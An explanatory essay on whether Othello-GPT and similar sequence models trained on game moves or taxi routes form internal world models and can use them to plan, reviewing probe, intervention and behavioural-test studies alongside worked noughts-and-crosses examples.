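# Can a language model that represents a game use that representation to plan?

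## What does it mean to say that a language model cannot use its model of a game?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a sequence. A token is usually a word or a piece of a word, but it can also be something else, such as a move in a game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They reported that it had formed an internal record of which discs stood on which squares. People have since argued about how to interpret such a record, and in particular about whether a network can use it to plan.

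Hacker News' *GPT-4* (2023), a thread on a programmers' forum about OpenAI's announcement of its model GPT-4, contains a blunt version of the sceptical answer. One participant described such models as applied statistics. Another, jakewins, disagreed and linked to The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, an article about the Othello experiment. A third, thomastjeffery, called the experiment "famously misleading" and wrote, "An LLM [large language model] does not play games, it plays plays."

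The argument behind the slogan goes roughly like this:

1. Every game in the training data followed the rules of Othello, so the structure of the game was already there in the moves. The network picked it up like any other pattern.
2. A person who has modelled Othello can use that model to strategize.
3. A language model can only continue a game with the patterns most familiar from its training data. It cannot invent a new strategy, and it cannot choose the winning one unless the data already recorded that choice.
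4. So anyone who speaks of the network as a player credits it with an ability that only the person has. This is what thomastjeffery means by personification.

The first step is true, but accepting it concedes less than it seems to. Othello-GPT received only moves, never a picture of the board. The moves determine the board, but a disc can change colour many times in a game, so its current colour still has to be worked out. A beginner with a rulebook and a list of moves would also have to work this out.

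The main reply in the thread was that strategy is irrelevant, because the researchers trained the network to predict which moves are legal. Nothing in the training indicated that Othello has a score or that a player can win, so the network's failure to strategize is not evidence that it couldn't.

The strength of that reply depends on which version of Othello-GPT is meant, because Li and colleagues trained the network on two different data sets. One held 20 million games of random legal moves. Othello players count their discs only after the last move, so the scoring rule had no effect on these games. They would be exactly the same if the player with fewer discs won. The reply is therefore correct for the network trained on them. The other data set drew on about 140,000 championship games by people who were presumably trying to win. It doesn't label moves as good or bad, but the moves contain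 plenty of information about what strong players do, so a network trained on them at least had strategy to imitate.

The critic accepted the point about training but still objected, "It found a model. That doesn't mean it can use the model." The other side replied that the network had used the model to predict legal moves, which was the only use anyone had investigated. The two sides disagree because the critic takes "use" to mean planning to win, while the other side takes it to mean any effect on the output.

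### How the network produces a move

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board. Four discs, two of each colour, start in the centre, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps one or more opposing discs along a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The mover then flips the trapped discs. The game ends when neither player has a legal move, and the player with more discs wins.

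Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 squares outside the centre its own token, so a game is a sequence of these tokens. Given the first part of a game, the network outputs a probability for each of the 60 tokens. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the penalty −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the move that came next. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT from random weights, and it has never processed a sentence of English. One participant in the Hacker News thread mistook it for an ordinary GPT model with some extra training on Othello.

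A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible move. Othello-GPT computes its policy in a single pass through eight successive layers, without writing down any intermediate steps. Many current systems instead call a model repeatedly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a "harness", code that calls the model in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing. We can learn little about what happens inside a single call from what such a system achieves over a hundred.

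Researchers use two tools to study what a network computes during a pass. A probe is a small classifier that takes the network's activations (the numbers that a layer passes on) and predicts a fact about the board, such as whether square E6 is black, white or empty. If the probe is accurate on games that were not in its training data, the activations carry that fact. An intervention tests whether the network's predictions depend on this information. The researcher records the network's predictions for a board B, then alters the activations until the probe's output matches a board B′ that differs from B in one disc, and lets the remaining layers run. If the network now predicts the moves that are legal on B′, the record of the board had a causal effect on the prediction. Li and colleagues reported success with both tools.

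None of this is search, which is how conventional game programs choose a move. A search program generates the positions that could follow from the current one, evaluates them and compares the moves that lead there. Some programs combine search with a neural network. The course notes *Game Intelligence as a Path to AGI, Othello as a Testbed (Detail)* describe AlphaZero-style training, in which a network supplies a policy and an estimate of the chance of winning, and these guide a search through possible continuations. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) contrasts AlphaZero, which is trained to win, with Othello-GPT, which is trained to predict a valid move that the data generator picked at random.

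### Craik's small-scale model

The idea of planning with a model is much older than language models. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that thought works by modelling reality. By a model he meant any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, whether or not it looks like that process. One of his examples is Kelvin's tide predictor, whose pulleys and levers combine oscillations of different frequencies into a curve that closely follows the level of the sea. Another is bridge design. An engineer can work out in thought whether a bridge will bear a train, which is cheaper than building bridges and sending a train over each.

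Craik's best-known passage concerns an organism that carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality *and of its own possible actions*. Such an organism can try out alternatives, conclude which is best, and react to situations before they arise. This is very nearly what thomastjeffery says a person can do with Othello and a language model cannot. (Strong players seem to do less of it than one might think. Affatigato (2026), in *How Many Moves Ahead do I Need to Calculate to Play Othello*, recalls the chess grandmaster Richard Réti's claim that he calculated, as a rule, not a single move.)

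Craik's two examples differ in whether there is a choice to make. The tide predictor is a good model and gives information about the future, but nobody chooses the tide. The engineer has several possible bridges and a standard for judging them. Using a model to choose, as the engineer does, also requires a set of possible actions and a way to rank their results, and a better model of the sea would supply neither.

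### A position in noughts and crosses

A game small enough to write out in full makes the difference concrete. Take this position, with X to move:

```
X O X
O O .
. X .
```

X has three legal moves but has to play middle right, because after either of the other two, O can complete the middle row and win on the next move.

Minimax is the simplest form of search. It scores each finished game from X's side (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and works backwards, on the assumption that X always picks the highest value available and O the lowest. Here is the whole tree:

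```
X to move: value 0, the highest of 0, -1 and -1
|
|-- X middle right (the block): value 0
|     |-- O bottom right, then X bottom left:   draw    0
|     |-- O bottom left,  then X bottom right:  X wins +1
|
|-- X bottom left: value -1
|     |-- O middle right:                       O wins -1
|     |-- O bottom right, then X middle right:  draw    0
|
|-- X bottom right: value -1
      |-- O middle right:                       O wins -1
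      |-- O bottom left,  then X middle right:  X wins +1
```

Minimax always blocks. It also works for Othello in principle, though the game tree is vastly larger. Computational Complexity's *Othello. Solved* (2023) describes a home-made 1980s program that could play the last 14 moves perfectly on an early IBM PC, and reports Hiroki Takizawa's announcement that perfect play by both sides from the start leads to a draw.

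Now replace the search with two networks that predict moves. The first learned from games of random legal play, the second from games by people who block in such positions 60% of the time and otherwise pick one of the two losing moves at random. If both have learned their task perfectly, the policies look like this:

| Policy | Middle right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor of random play | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
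| Predictor of 60% blockers | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Minimax | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose each policy picks its moves in these proportions against an opponent who never misses a win. From here, the predictor of random play loses two games in three, the predictor of 60% blockers loses two in five, and minimax never loses. Yet neither predictor has made a mistake in predicting its players. Training would penalize the second network for playing better. Its average penalty on the 60% blockers is about 0.95, using natural logarithms. If it gave the block 98% and the other moves 1% each, the penalty would rise to about 1.85, because it would have given only 1% to the move played in the 40% of games where the player fails to block. So a network may have complete information about the board and still lose simply because it was trained to predict players who make losing moves.

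The opposite inference fails too. If the second network always plays its most probable move, it blocks every time, and an observer could not distinguish it from minimax in this position. It may have computed that O is about to complete a row, or it may have learned that people tend to fill a gap next to two noughts, without computing any future position. Even a card printed with "middle right" would give the same move. In *How to play a game*, Lantz uses a card of optimal blackjack instructions to argue that a strategy does not play a game, although a person who follows the card does. That sounds much like "it plays plays", and it shows that the slogan mixes a question about the proper use of the word "play" with a question about what the network computes, and experiments can examine only the second.

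### Five claims in one phrase

"The network can use its model of the game" may mean any of the following.

1. The information is present: the activations carry the position, and a probe can read it off them.
2. The information affects the output: if a researcher changes it, the predictions change in the way that its content says they should.
3. The network computes future positions from the present one.
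4. The network chooses moves by a goal: it compares where the moves lead and prefers the one that does best by some standard, such as winning.
5. It does this reliably in unfamiliar positions, unlike those in its training data.

When thomastjeffery says that a language model cannot choose the winning strategy or invent a new one, the claim is about whether it can choose moves to reach a goal and handle unfamiliar positions. The people who replied argued that the model contains the information and that this information affects its output. Both sides could be right about Othello-GPT. But thomastjeffery's claim covers all language models, and an experiment in which nobody asked the network to win is poor evidence for that.

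Enthusiasts confuse the claims just as easily. Li and colleagues measured how often the network's top prediction was a legal move, but George Musser wrote in Scientific American that the network became "a nearly perfect player", a line MIT News quotes. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) likewise conclude in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that the language models they tested "learn to play Othello". The newsletter piece *Does AI understand the world* concludes from the board record in Othello-GPT that language models understand the world to some extent.

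Evidence for one of the five is not evidence for the next. Information can be present in a network and have no useful effect, as in the Othello experiment. Li and colleagues also trained probes on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights. Those probes misclassified roughly 26% of squares, compared with 47% for always answering "empty", because even a random network preserves some information about the moves. Yet the untrained network's top-ranked move was illegal 93% of the time.

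A model can also use information about the board to produce its output without looking ahead. The predictor of random play needs information about which squares are empty and whether someone has already completed a line and ended the game. It can then assign each of the three legal moves a probability of one third, since what O might do next doesn't affect those probabilities.

To plan, a model must also use the future positions it computes to choose a move, and this step is easier to miss. The model that predicts a block 60% of the time might compute that O is about to win, because this helps it predict what people do. It would then be looking ahead, but its policy would still be 60/20/20. Like the tide predictor, it would have information about the future but no standard for ranking one future above another. An experimenter who found a representation of the threatened row inside the network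 would have found look-ahead, but would still need to show that the network prefers moves because they avoid the loss.

Minimax handles any legal position in noughts and crosses, however rare, because it applies the rules afresh each time. A network could behave like minimax in positions that were common in its training data and fail elsewhere, and a test on common positions would not reveal the failure. One participant in the Hacker News thread proposed testing Othello-GPT on a larger or smaller board, and guessed that the findings would no longer hold if anyone asked about square N13. Nobody can test the existing network on a larger board, because none of the 60 tokens in its vocabulary stands for a square outside the 8×8 board.

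## Does a network trained on lists of Othello moves represent the board?

Li and colleagues first had to rule out the possibility that Othello-GPT succeeded by memorizing its training games and repeating them.

Li and colleagues used the same network design for both data sets. Each of the network's eight layers contains eight attention heads, components that carry information from earlier moves in the list to later ones. At each layer the network holds 512 numbers for every move so far. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a later study of a network with this design, gives its size as 25.3 million parameters, far smaller than commercial language models. Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of the championship games for testing and generated another 3.8 million random games to test on. At every point in every test game, they checked whether the network's most probable move was legal. That move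 was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on random games and 5.17% of the time for the network trained on championship games, which had less than a hundredth as many training games.

As a control, the researchers trained a fresh network on 20 million new random games. Black can open with C5, D6, E3 or F4, but none of these games opened with C5. This removed a quarter of the game tree, yet the network's error rate was only 0.02% on test games that were not in its training data. A person could have made up for the missing games by noticing that every game opening with C5 is a rotation or reflection of a game with another opening. But the network started from 60 arbitrary labels, which don't show that C4 is the square below B4. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so some positions in the test games may well have come up in training. However, the network receives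 only lists of moves, never positions, so it could not have found the answer by recalling lists from its training data.

### Reading the board with a probe

A network that hasn't memorized games could still predict legal moves using some set of shortcuts, without representing the board. So Li and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the 512 numbers *x* that a layer holds for the latest move. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each of the three states and turns the sums into probabilities, softmax(*Wx*). A nonlinear probe first passes the numbers through another layer, giving softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The extra layer lets the probe respond to combinations, such as two conditions that hold at once, which a weighted sum can't do in general.

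This table gives the share of squares that each probe got wrong at the layer where it did best:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe is barely more accurate on a trained network than on an untrained one. The nonlinear probe recovers almost the whole board from the network trained on random games. It recovers somewhat less from the network trained on championship games, which also predicts more illegal moves.

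The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* raises the possibility that the probe behind the 1.7% figure, rather than the network, computed the board. The list of moves determines the board, so the board can be computed from any activations that preserve the list, and a nonlinear probe does some computation of its own.

The same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network, so it cannot work out the board from just any encoding of the moves. This only partly rules out the possibility that the probe, rather than the trained network, works out the board, because training might have encoded the moves in a way that makes the probe's task easier. Even if the network does compute the board, its later layers might not use it. The probe's score would be the same, because it depends only on the activations and not on what the network does with them.

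### Changing one disc

Finding out whether the record has any effect requires changing it. Suppose the list of moves so far contains only C5 (the letters are rows). Black's new disc has flipped D5. The left-hand board marks White's three legal replies with plus signs. The right-hand board is the same except that E5 is white.

```
    the real board           the edited board
       3 4 5 6                  3 4 5 6
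    B  . . . .               B  . . + .
    C  . + X +               C  + + X +
    D  . X X .               D  . X X .
    E  . O X +               E  . O O .
    F  . . . .               F  . . . .
```

The + signs mark O's legal moves. The edited board changes the piece at E5 from X to O, which makes B5 and C3 legal and E6 illegal. C4 and C6 are legal on both boards.

    X black   O white   + legal move for White
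```

Changing the disc on E5 from black to white changes White's legal moves. White can no longer play E6, because a disc there would trap nothing, but can now play B5 and C3. If the network predicts moves from its record of the board, then changing E5 in that record should remove E6 from its predictions and add B5 and C3, even though the list of moves still contains only C5.

The procedure of Li and colleagues works like this:

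1. Run the network on the list of moves up to a chosen layer, and take the activations *x* for the latest move.
2. Compare the board that the nonlinear probe reads from *x* with the target board *B*′. Then adjust *x* so that the mismatch *L* shrinks, *x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*, where α sets the size of the step, and repeat. The weights of the network and of the probe stay as they are.
3. Put *x*′ back, run the next layer, and edit again, up to the last layer.
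4. Take the network's *N* most probable moves, where *N* is the number of legal moves on *B*′, and count the errors: illegal moves that made the list plus legal moves that didn't.

The edit must be repeated because attention heads in the next layer also draw on the unedited activations of earlier moves, which partly restores the original disc. Starting at the fourth layer worked best. The record of the board is not yet reliable in the earliest layers, and an edit in the deepest layers leaves the network too little computation to turn the new board into new moves.

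On the edited board above, *N* is four. If the network's top four were C4, C6, B5 and E6, that would count as two errors, one for including E6 and one for leaving out C3. Over 1,000 test positions, the network's predictions before the edit averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited boards. After the edit, they averaged 0.12, or about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

A second set of 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach. The edited board above is unreachable in this way, because after one move Black always has four discs and White has one. In this second set, the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have learned the replies to such boards from training games, so its later layers must derive them from the discs.

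The edit also optimizes only for the board, not for moves, so it is unlikely to produce the right moves by accident. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step computation in which the network updates its record of the board and then uses that record to predict legal moves. The second step could be one general procedure or a large collection of local rules.

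### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probe had failed because it was trained to predict whether a disc was black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg instead trained a linear probe to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. It classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% at best for black and white. *From States to Dynamics* reports accuracies between 99.4% and 99.5% for the sixth to eighth layers, on 1,000 games that the probe had not been trained on.

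Some algebra shows why changing the labels makes such a difference. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *m* and *t* have the same sign, so its colour is given by the product *mt*. Suppose the activations contain *m* and *t*, and a linear probe computes *am* + *bt* + *c*, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black when *m* and *t* are both +1 or both −1. The probe's outputs for these two cases add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. The outputs for the two white cases also add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be negative. No weights can meet both conditions, but a nonlinear probe can compute *mt*, which is why it could read the colours.

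The black-and-white probe's score fits this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty in Li and colleagues' data, so a probe that identified every empty square and chose the colour of each disc at random would be right about 76% of the time.

Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" is also simpler for this task than labelling them black and white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) points out that the network alternates between the two players, and that the rule for a legal move mentions only one's own discs and the opponent's. With these labels, the same rule works on every turn.

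The recoding also matters because it lets a linear probe read the board, and a linear probe computes only a weighted sum, which is too simple to replay a game and flip the discs. *Agentic Large Language Models* therefore presents the linear result as the answer to the worry that the probe did the computing. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared linear probes with a predictor that receives a summary of who placed each disc but never simulates a flip. For black, white and empty, the predictor got 80% of squares right and the linear probe 74%, so the probe gave no evidence that the network had computed anything beyond where the players had put their discs. For "mine" and "theirs", the same kind of summary reached 81% and the linear probe 99%. By his measure, the probe recovered 92% of the gap between the simple predictor and a perfect score, and nearly all of that gap comes from flipped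 discs.

Garg's nonlinear colour probe recovered only 45% of the corresponding gap, while Li and colleagues' 1.7% error rate would mean recovering about 90%. The two tests differ in their details, but such a large discrepancy suggests that a nonlinear probe's score can depend heavily on the choice of probe. Garg's method does not test whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

A linear code also makes the intervention simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as repeated gradient steps had. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

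### How the network might compute the board

Othello-GPT has too few layers to work out the board by replaying a full game from the four starting discs and flipping discs after each move. Each update depends on the one before, so replaying a 60-move game in a single pass would take about 60 layers, and the network has eight.

Nanda and colleagues worked out parts of what happens instead. Empty squares are easy to identify because once a square such as C5 appears in the list, it stays occupied for the rest of the game. The attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares the players have used, and a linear probe placed right after them can tell empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time. Some heads draw only on the moves of the player about to move, and others only on the opponent's, which is consistent with the network recording pieces as "mine" and "yours".

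They also found that the network encodes which discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one such disc, the predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal had it not flipped. The average number of errors was 0.49, compared with 1.69 without the intervention. This hints at how the network works out the current colours, but is far from a full account of the calculation.

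There is also some evidence about the board's layout. Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their probes, with one point per square, and the points for the trained networks somewhat resembled the 8×8 grid, more so than those for an untrained network. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) takes up the same issue, on the grounds that squares and colours are distinct concepts and a set of separate probes does not capture this.

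### A record that the network does not use

Hazineh and colleagues trained a series of smaller networks on random games and found that one of them represented the board without appearing to use it. This was their smallest network, with one layer and one attention head. It predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could recover the board from it about as accurately as from the first layer of the full-size network, where the probe's accuracy was 91%. But when they edited the board representation, the predictions did not change to match the edited board. This makes sense, because a one-layer network has no later layer that could use the representation. In a network with four layers and one head, edits had much the same effect as in the full-size network.

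Similarly, in the full-size network, edits to a single layer worked mainly in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, even though the probe was close to its most accurate there. By that point, the network has apparently already used its representation of the board to compute its moves, so changing the representation no longer affects them.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found that, in the final layer, the directions that most affect a board probe are almost at right angles to those that most affect the predicted move. The paper concludes that the causal link between the probe and the prediction is weak. But the same result would appear if the board record in the final layer were left over from earlier layers, so the finding doesn't show whether the middle layers use that record. The paper's other evidence is harder to dismiss. When its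 adversarial move sequences led a network to predict an illegal move, the probe's board matched the real position better than it matched the prediction. So a network can hold a largely correct record of the board and still produce a move that the record rules out.

The evidence from late in the game is more mixed, even for Othello-GPT. Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits had most effect in early positions, and suggested that the network may later rely on surface statistics. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30 onwards, the network increasingly got all the predicted moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. When few empty squares are left and most of them are legal moves, a network can often predict the moves correctly without representing the whole board. Yet when Nanda and colleagues edited the board record in 1,000 late positions, the predictions still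 averaged only 0.11 errors. Their results may differ from those of Hazineh and colleagues because they edited every layer rather than one at a time. Most likely, the network has more than one way of finding legal moves, and using the board record remains one of them until the end of the game.

### Other networks and another game

Yuan and Søgaard's 2025 paper extends the Othello test to seven language models: GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. It reports accuracies of "up to 99%" on what it calls unsupervised grounding, which tests how well one can match up the models' learned representations without using labelled examples. A high score is evidence that quite different models arrive at similar representations of the board. It doesn't measure how well the models play or what happens to their predictions when someone edits the board.

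The results for checkers are weaker. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained networks to predict game records one character at a time, so that a move such as "10-15" takes five predictions. They trained the networks on either 22,607 games between people or 16 million random games. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were about 87% accurate on both eight-layer networks, compared with 76% on an untrained one. This is some evidence that the networks represent the board, but the accuracy is far below the 99% reached in Othello.

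The two checkers networks differed sharply in what they did with it. The researchers generated 100 games from each trained network and counted the legal moves up to the first invalid character. The one trained on human games produced 4,808. The one trained on random games managed only something in the region of a hundred, although its record of the board was just as good. Joshi and colleagues did no interventions, and name this as a limitation, so for checkers there is evidence that the information is present and none that it affects the moves. (For chess, Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network on real games, which raises the further question of how well such a network plays.)

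### Legality and strategy

Li and colleagues also used their edits to map which discs matter to a prediction. They changed the record one square at a time and noted how far the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too. The researchers explain that expert moves depend on complex features of the whole board, and they say this network learned to make strategically good moves. The maps support the idea that it uses more of the board, as one would expect of a network trained to predict experts, but they don't measure how good its moves are or show whether it compares the positions those moves lead to.

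For the network trained on random games, the evidence supports two parts of the claim that it can use its model: it contains information about the board, and it uses that information to predict which moves are legal. The experiment could not show whether the network also uses the information for strategy, because training on random games did not reward it for favouring winning moves.

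## Is what the network has learned a model of the game or many separate rules?

A planner has to generate future positions as well as represent the present board. Almost all the positions in the minimax tree for noughts and crosses had not occurred, and the search had to generate them before it could compare them. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines an Othello-like game by a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal on any board, and an update rule that gives the new board after a move. Othello-GPT needs the update rule only for moves already in its list, whereas a planner has to apply it to moves that nobody has made, and then apply it again to the resulting boards.

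Small errors therefore matter more for planning than for predicting the next move. If each update is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the board ten moves ahead is right about 90% of the time. At 95% per update, this drops to about 60%.

### Rules about a few squares

In 2024 Lin and colleagues, a group of student researchers, described Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics". They conjectured that it works out the colours of the discs with many rules of thumb, each about a small part of the board, rather than with one compact procedure. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, an essay on this debate, describes a rule they found in a single neuron, a unit that outputs one number. The rule is that if the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the player who has just moved.

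This rule often works because a disc played on A4 has to trap at least one other disc, and the line through B4 and C4 is a likely place for that to happen. Trapped discs take the mover's colour, which the disc at the far end of the line already has. The rule fails when A4 traps discs only along a different line, because B4 and C4 then keep their colours. It also covers only A4, so the same pattern one square along needs another rule. According to the essay, some of the rules contradict each other, but together they almost always produce the right board.

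*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes an automated search for such rules. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict how active the neuron would be. Each path through the tree had at most four questions, which could be about the contents of any square, the latest move or the discs it flipped. Paths that end in high activity can be read as rules. One typical pattern is an empty square, an opposing disc and one's own disc in a row along a diagonal, which makes the empty square a legal move.

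In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. Describing the other neurons may take rules with more than four questions, or rules of this kind may not describe them at all.

The researchers also switched neurons off. For each of the 60 playable squares they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, and silenced the neurons whose rules matched one of them. They then compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other one was. The table leaves out the 12 squares around the centre, where the effect was less specific:

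| Loss of probability for the legal move | Silenced pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| More than 99% | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% |

The damage was far from equal in the two columns, which is good evidence for separate rules, because a single procedure for every line on the board should have led to about equal damage. Yet most moves kept more than a tenth of their probability, and the network's accuracy in ranking legal moves above illegal ones fell only from 99.995% to 99.8%, so the network must have other ways of finding the same moves. The paper cites Maar (2025) on "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow local rules.

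That last exception matters for planning because the update rule has to flip discs. The evidence for neat local rules is strongest in the sixth and seventh layers, where the network turns a board into legal moves. It is less clear how the network arrives at the board.

### Two routes to one position

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested what networks predict instead of examining their neurons. They distrusted the usual measure, the share of predictions that are legal, because a program can score well on it with no information about the board. Their example is a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that chooses columns at random picks a legal one in over 99% of positions.

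Noughts and crosses shows what they tested instead. Number the squares from 1 to 9, row by row. In both of these positions it is X's turn, and the digits mark empty squares:

```
    Position A        Position B

     X X 3             O O 3
     O O 6             X X 6
     7 8 9             7 8 9
```

| Moves so far, X first | Position |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 2, 5 | A |
| 2, 5, 1, 4 | A |
| 4, 1, 5, 2 | B |

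The top two lists lead to the same position, so any moves that can follow one can follow the other. If a network allows "6, 3" after one list but not the other, it is treating the same position as two different ones. Vafa and colleagues call checking for this error a test of compression.

The bottom list contains the same four squares but leads to a different position. A network should be able to tell A from B, but we can't judge whether it does from its next prediction, because squares 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9 are legal in both. The difference appears one move later, because "3, 7" is possible in B but not in A, where the game ends when X takes square 3. Checking whether the network recognizes this difference is a test of distinction. The test is based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that any two truly different states have some continuation, possibly a long one, that is valid from only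 one of them.

The researchers counted a move as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1%. To test compression, they sampled 30 long continuations that the network allowed after one list in a pair and checked whether it also allowed them after the other. This test is strict, because the pair failed if the network rejected even one continuation.

They applied the tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained, and to networks that they trained themselves on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each taxi sequence gives an origin, a destination and then a series of turns. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and the routes were either shortest paths, shortest paths with some noise to imitate traffic, or random walks. In this table, 1 is a perfect score, and the distinction column gives the share of distinguishing continuations that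 the network got right:

| Network and training data | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The Othello network trained on random games passes almost perfectly. Regardless of how its individual neurons work, their combined output is consistent with the board well beyond the next move. This paper therefore counts only against the championship version of Othello-GPT.

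Even there, the score of zero is partly unfair. Experts rarely play some legal moves, so a perfect predictor of experts would give those moves a probability below 1% and score lower on distinction. The order of moves may also carry information about who is playing, and so about what comes next.

The results with detours are harder to explain away. The researchers let each Othello network play out games, but sometimes made a detour by replacing its move with a random legal one. When they replaced 1% of moves, only 66% of the championship network's games remained legal throughout, and when they replaced 10%, only 5% did. At the 1% rate, only about 45% of 60-move games would contain a detour, so a single detour must have been enough to cause an illegal move in most of the games that had one. The network trained on random games kept at least 97% of its games legal, even when half the moves were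 detours.

The taxi networks behaved similarly. Without detours, the one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97% of the time. With random detours at 1% of turns, 69% of its routes were valid. This fell to 8% with detours at 10% of turns, and to none at 50%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time with random detours at 50% of turns. It did worse when the researchers forced it to take the legal turn it had ranked lowest, and when they did this at 75% of turns, about half of its routes were valid.

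This is awkward for planning because the networks trained on goal-directed behaviour, such as expert games and shortest routes, learned the least about what happens outside the usual moves and routes. The networks trained on random moves learned the structure much better, but the Othello network among them had no good moves to imitate.

### A second look at the taxi network

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. This map had streets pointing in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. As a control, they drew a map from real routes with errors added as often as the network made them, and it was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

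Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the same network's internal activity and found a separate pattern for almost every intersection. They then "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the pattern for its present intersection and adding the pattern for another one near the destination. The network's next turn was correct for the new location in 93% of 200 trials with this edit, and in none without it.

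They also came close to measuring an update rule. They inserted the pattern for an intersection, fed in a turn, and looked at which intersection's pattern grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 77% of streets. That is far above chance among thousands of intersections, but a planner that had to chain such updates would be in the right place after five turns only about a quarter of the time, if the errors were independent. (The edit is artificial, and on ordinary journeys the network keeps track of its position much better than this.)

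Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network failed the earlier tests because it lost track of its location, even though its map was good. The patterns for different intersections overlap. On long journeys that are still far from their destination, which are very rare in the training data, the signal for the true intersection weakens and a wrong one can replace it. They examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that went on to fail, the network represented the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes, and the errors arose later, in the continuations.

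The researchers' repair partly supports this explanation. When they strengthened the correct position after every move, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with detours rose from 63% to 72%, but many attempts still failed. The explanation does not extend to the networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths. The researchers could reliably read off only 13% and 17% of intersections from those two, so the original conclusion looks right for them.

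### Same legal moves, different best move

Positions A and B also show how a network could predict legal moves perfectly and still lack what a planner needs. Both positions allow the same five moves, so the network could represent them identically at this point and still predict the legal moves correctly. Its later predictions wouldn't have to suffer either, because it still has the list of moves played and can work out the difference between the positions when that affects which moves are legal. But X wins immediately with square 3 in A and with square 6 in B, and a planner that relied on the merged representation couldn't tell which of the two to play.

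Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for this kind of merging in networks trained on Othello. They labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, trained the network a little further on 100 labelled examples, and recorded the labels it gave to other lists of moves. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that draws on the board when it learns a new task should give the same label to lists that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the scores were:

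| Network | Same board: before Othello training | Same board: after | Different boards: before | Different boards: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

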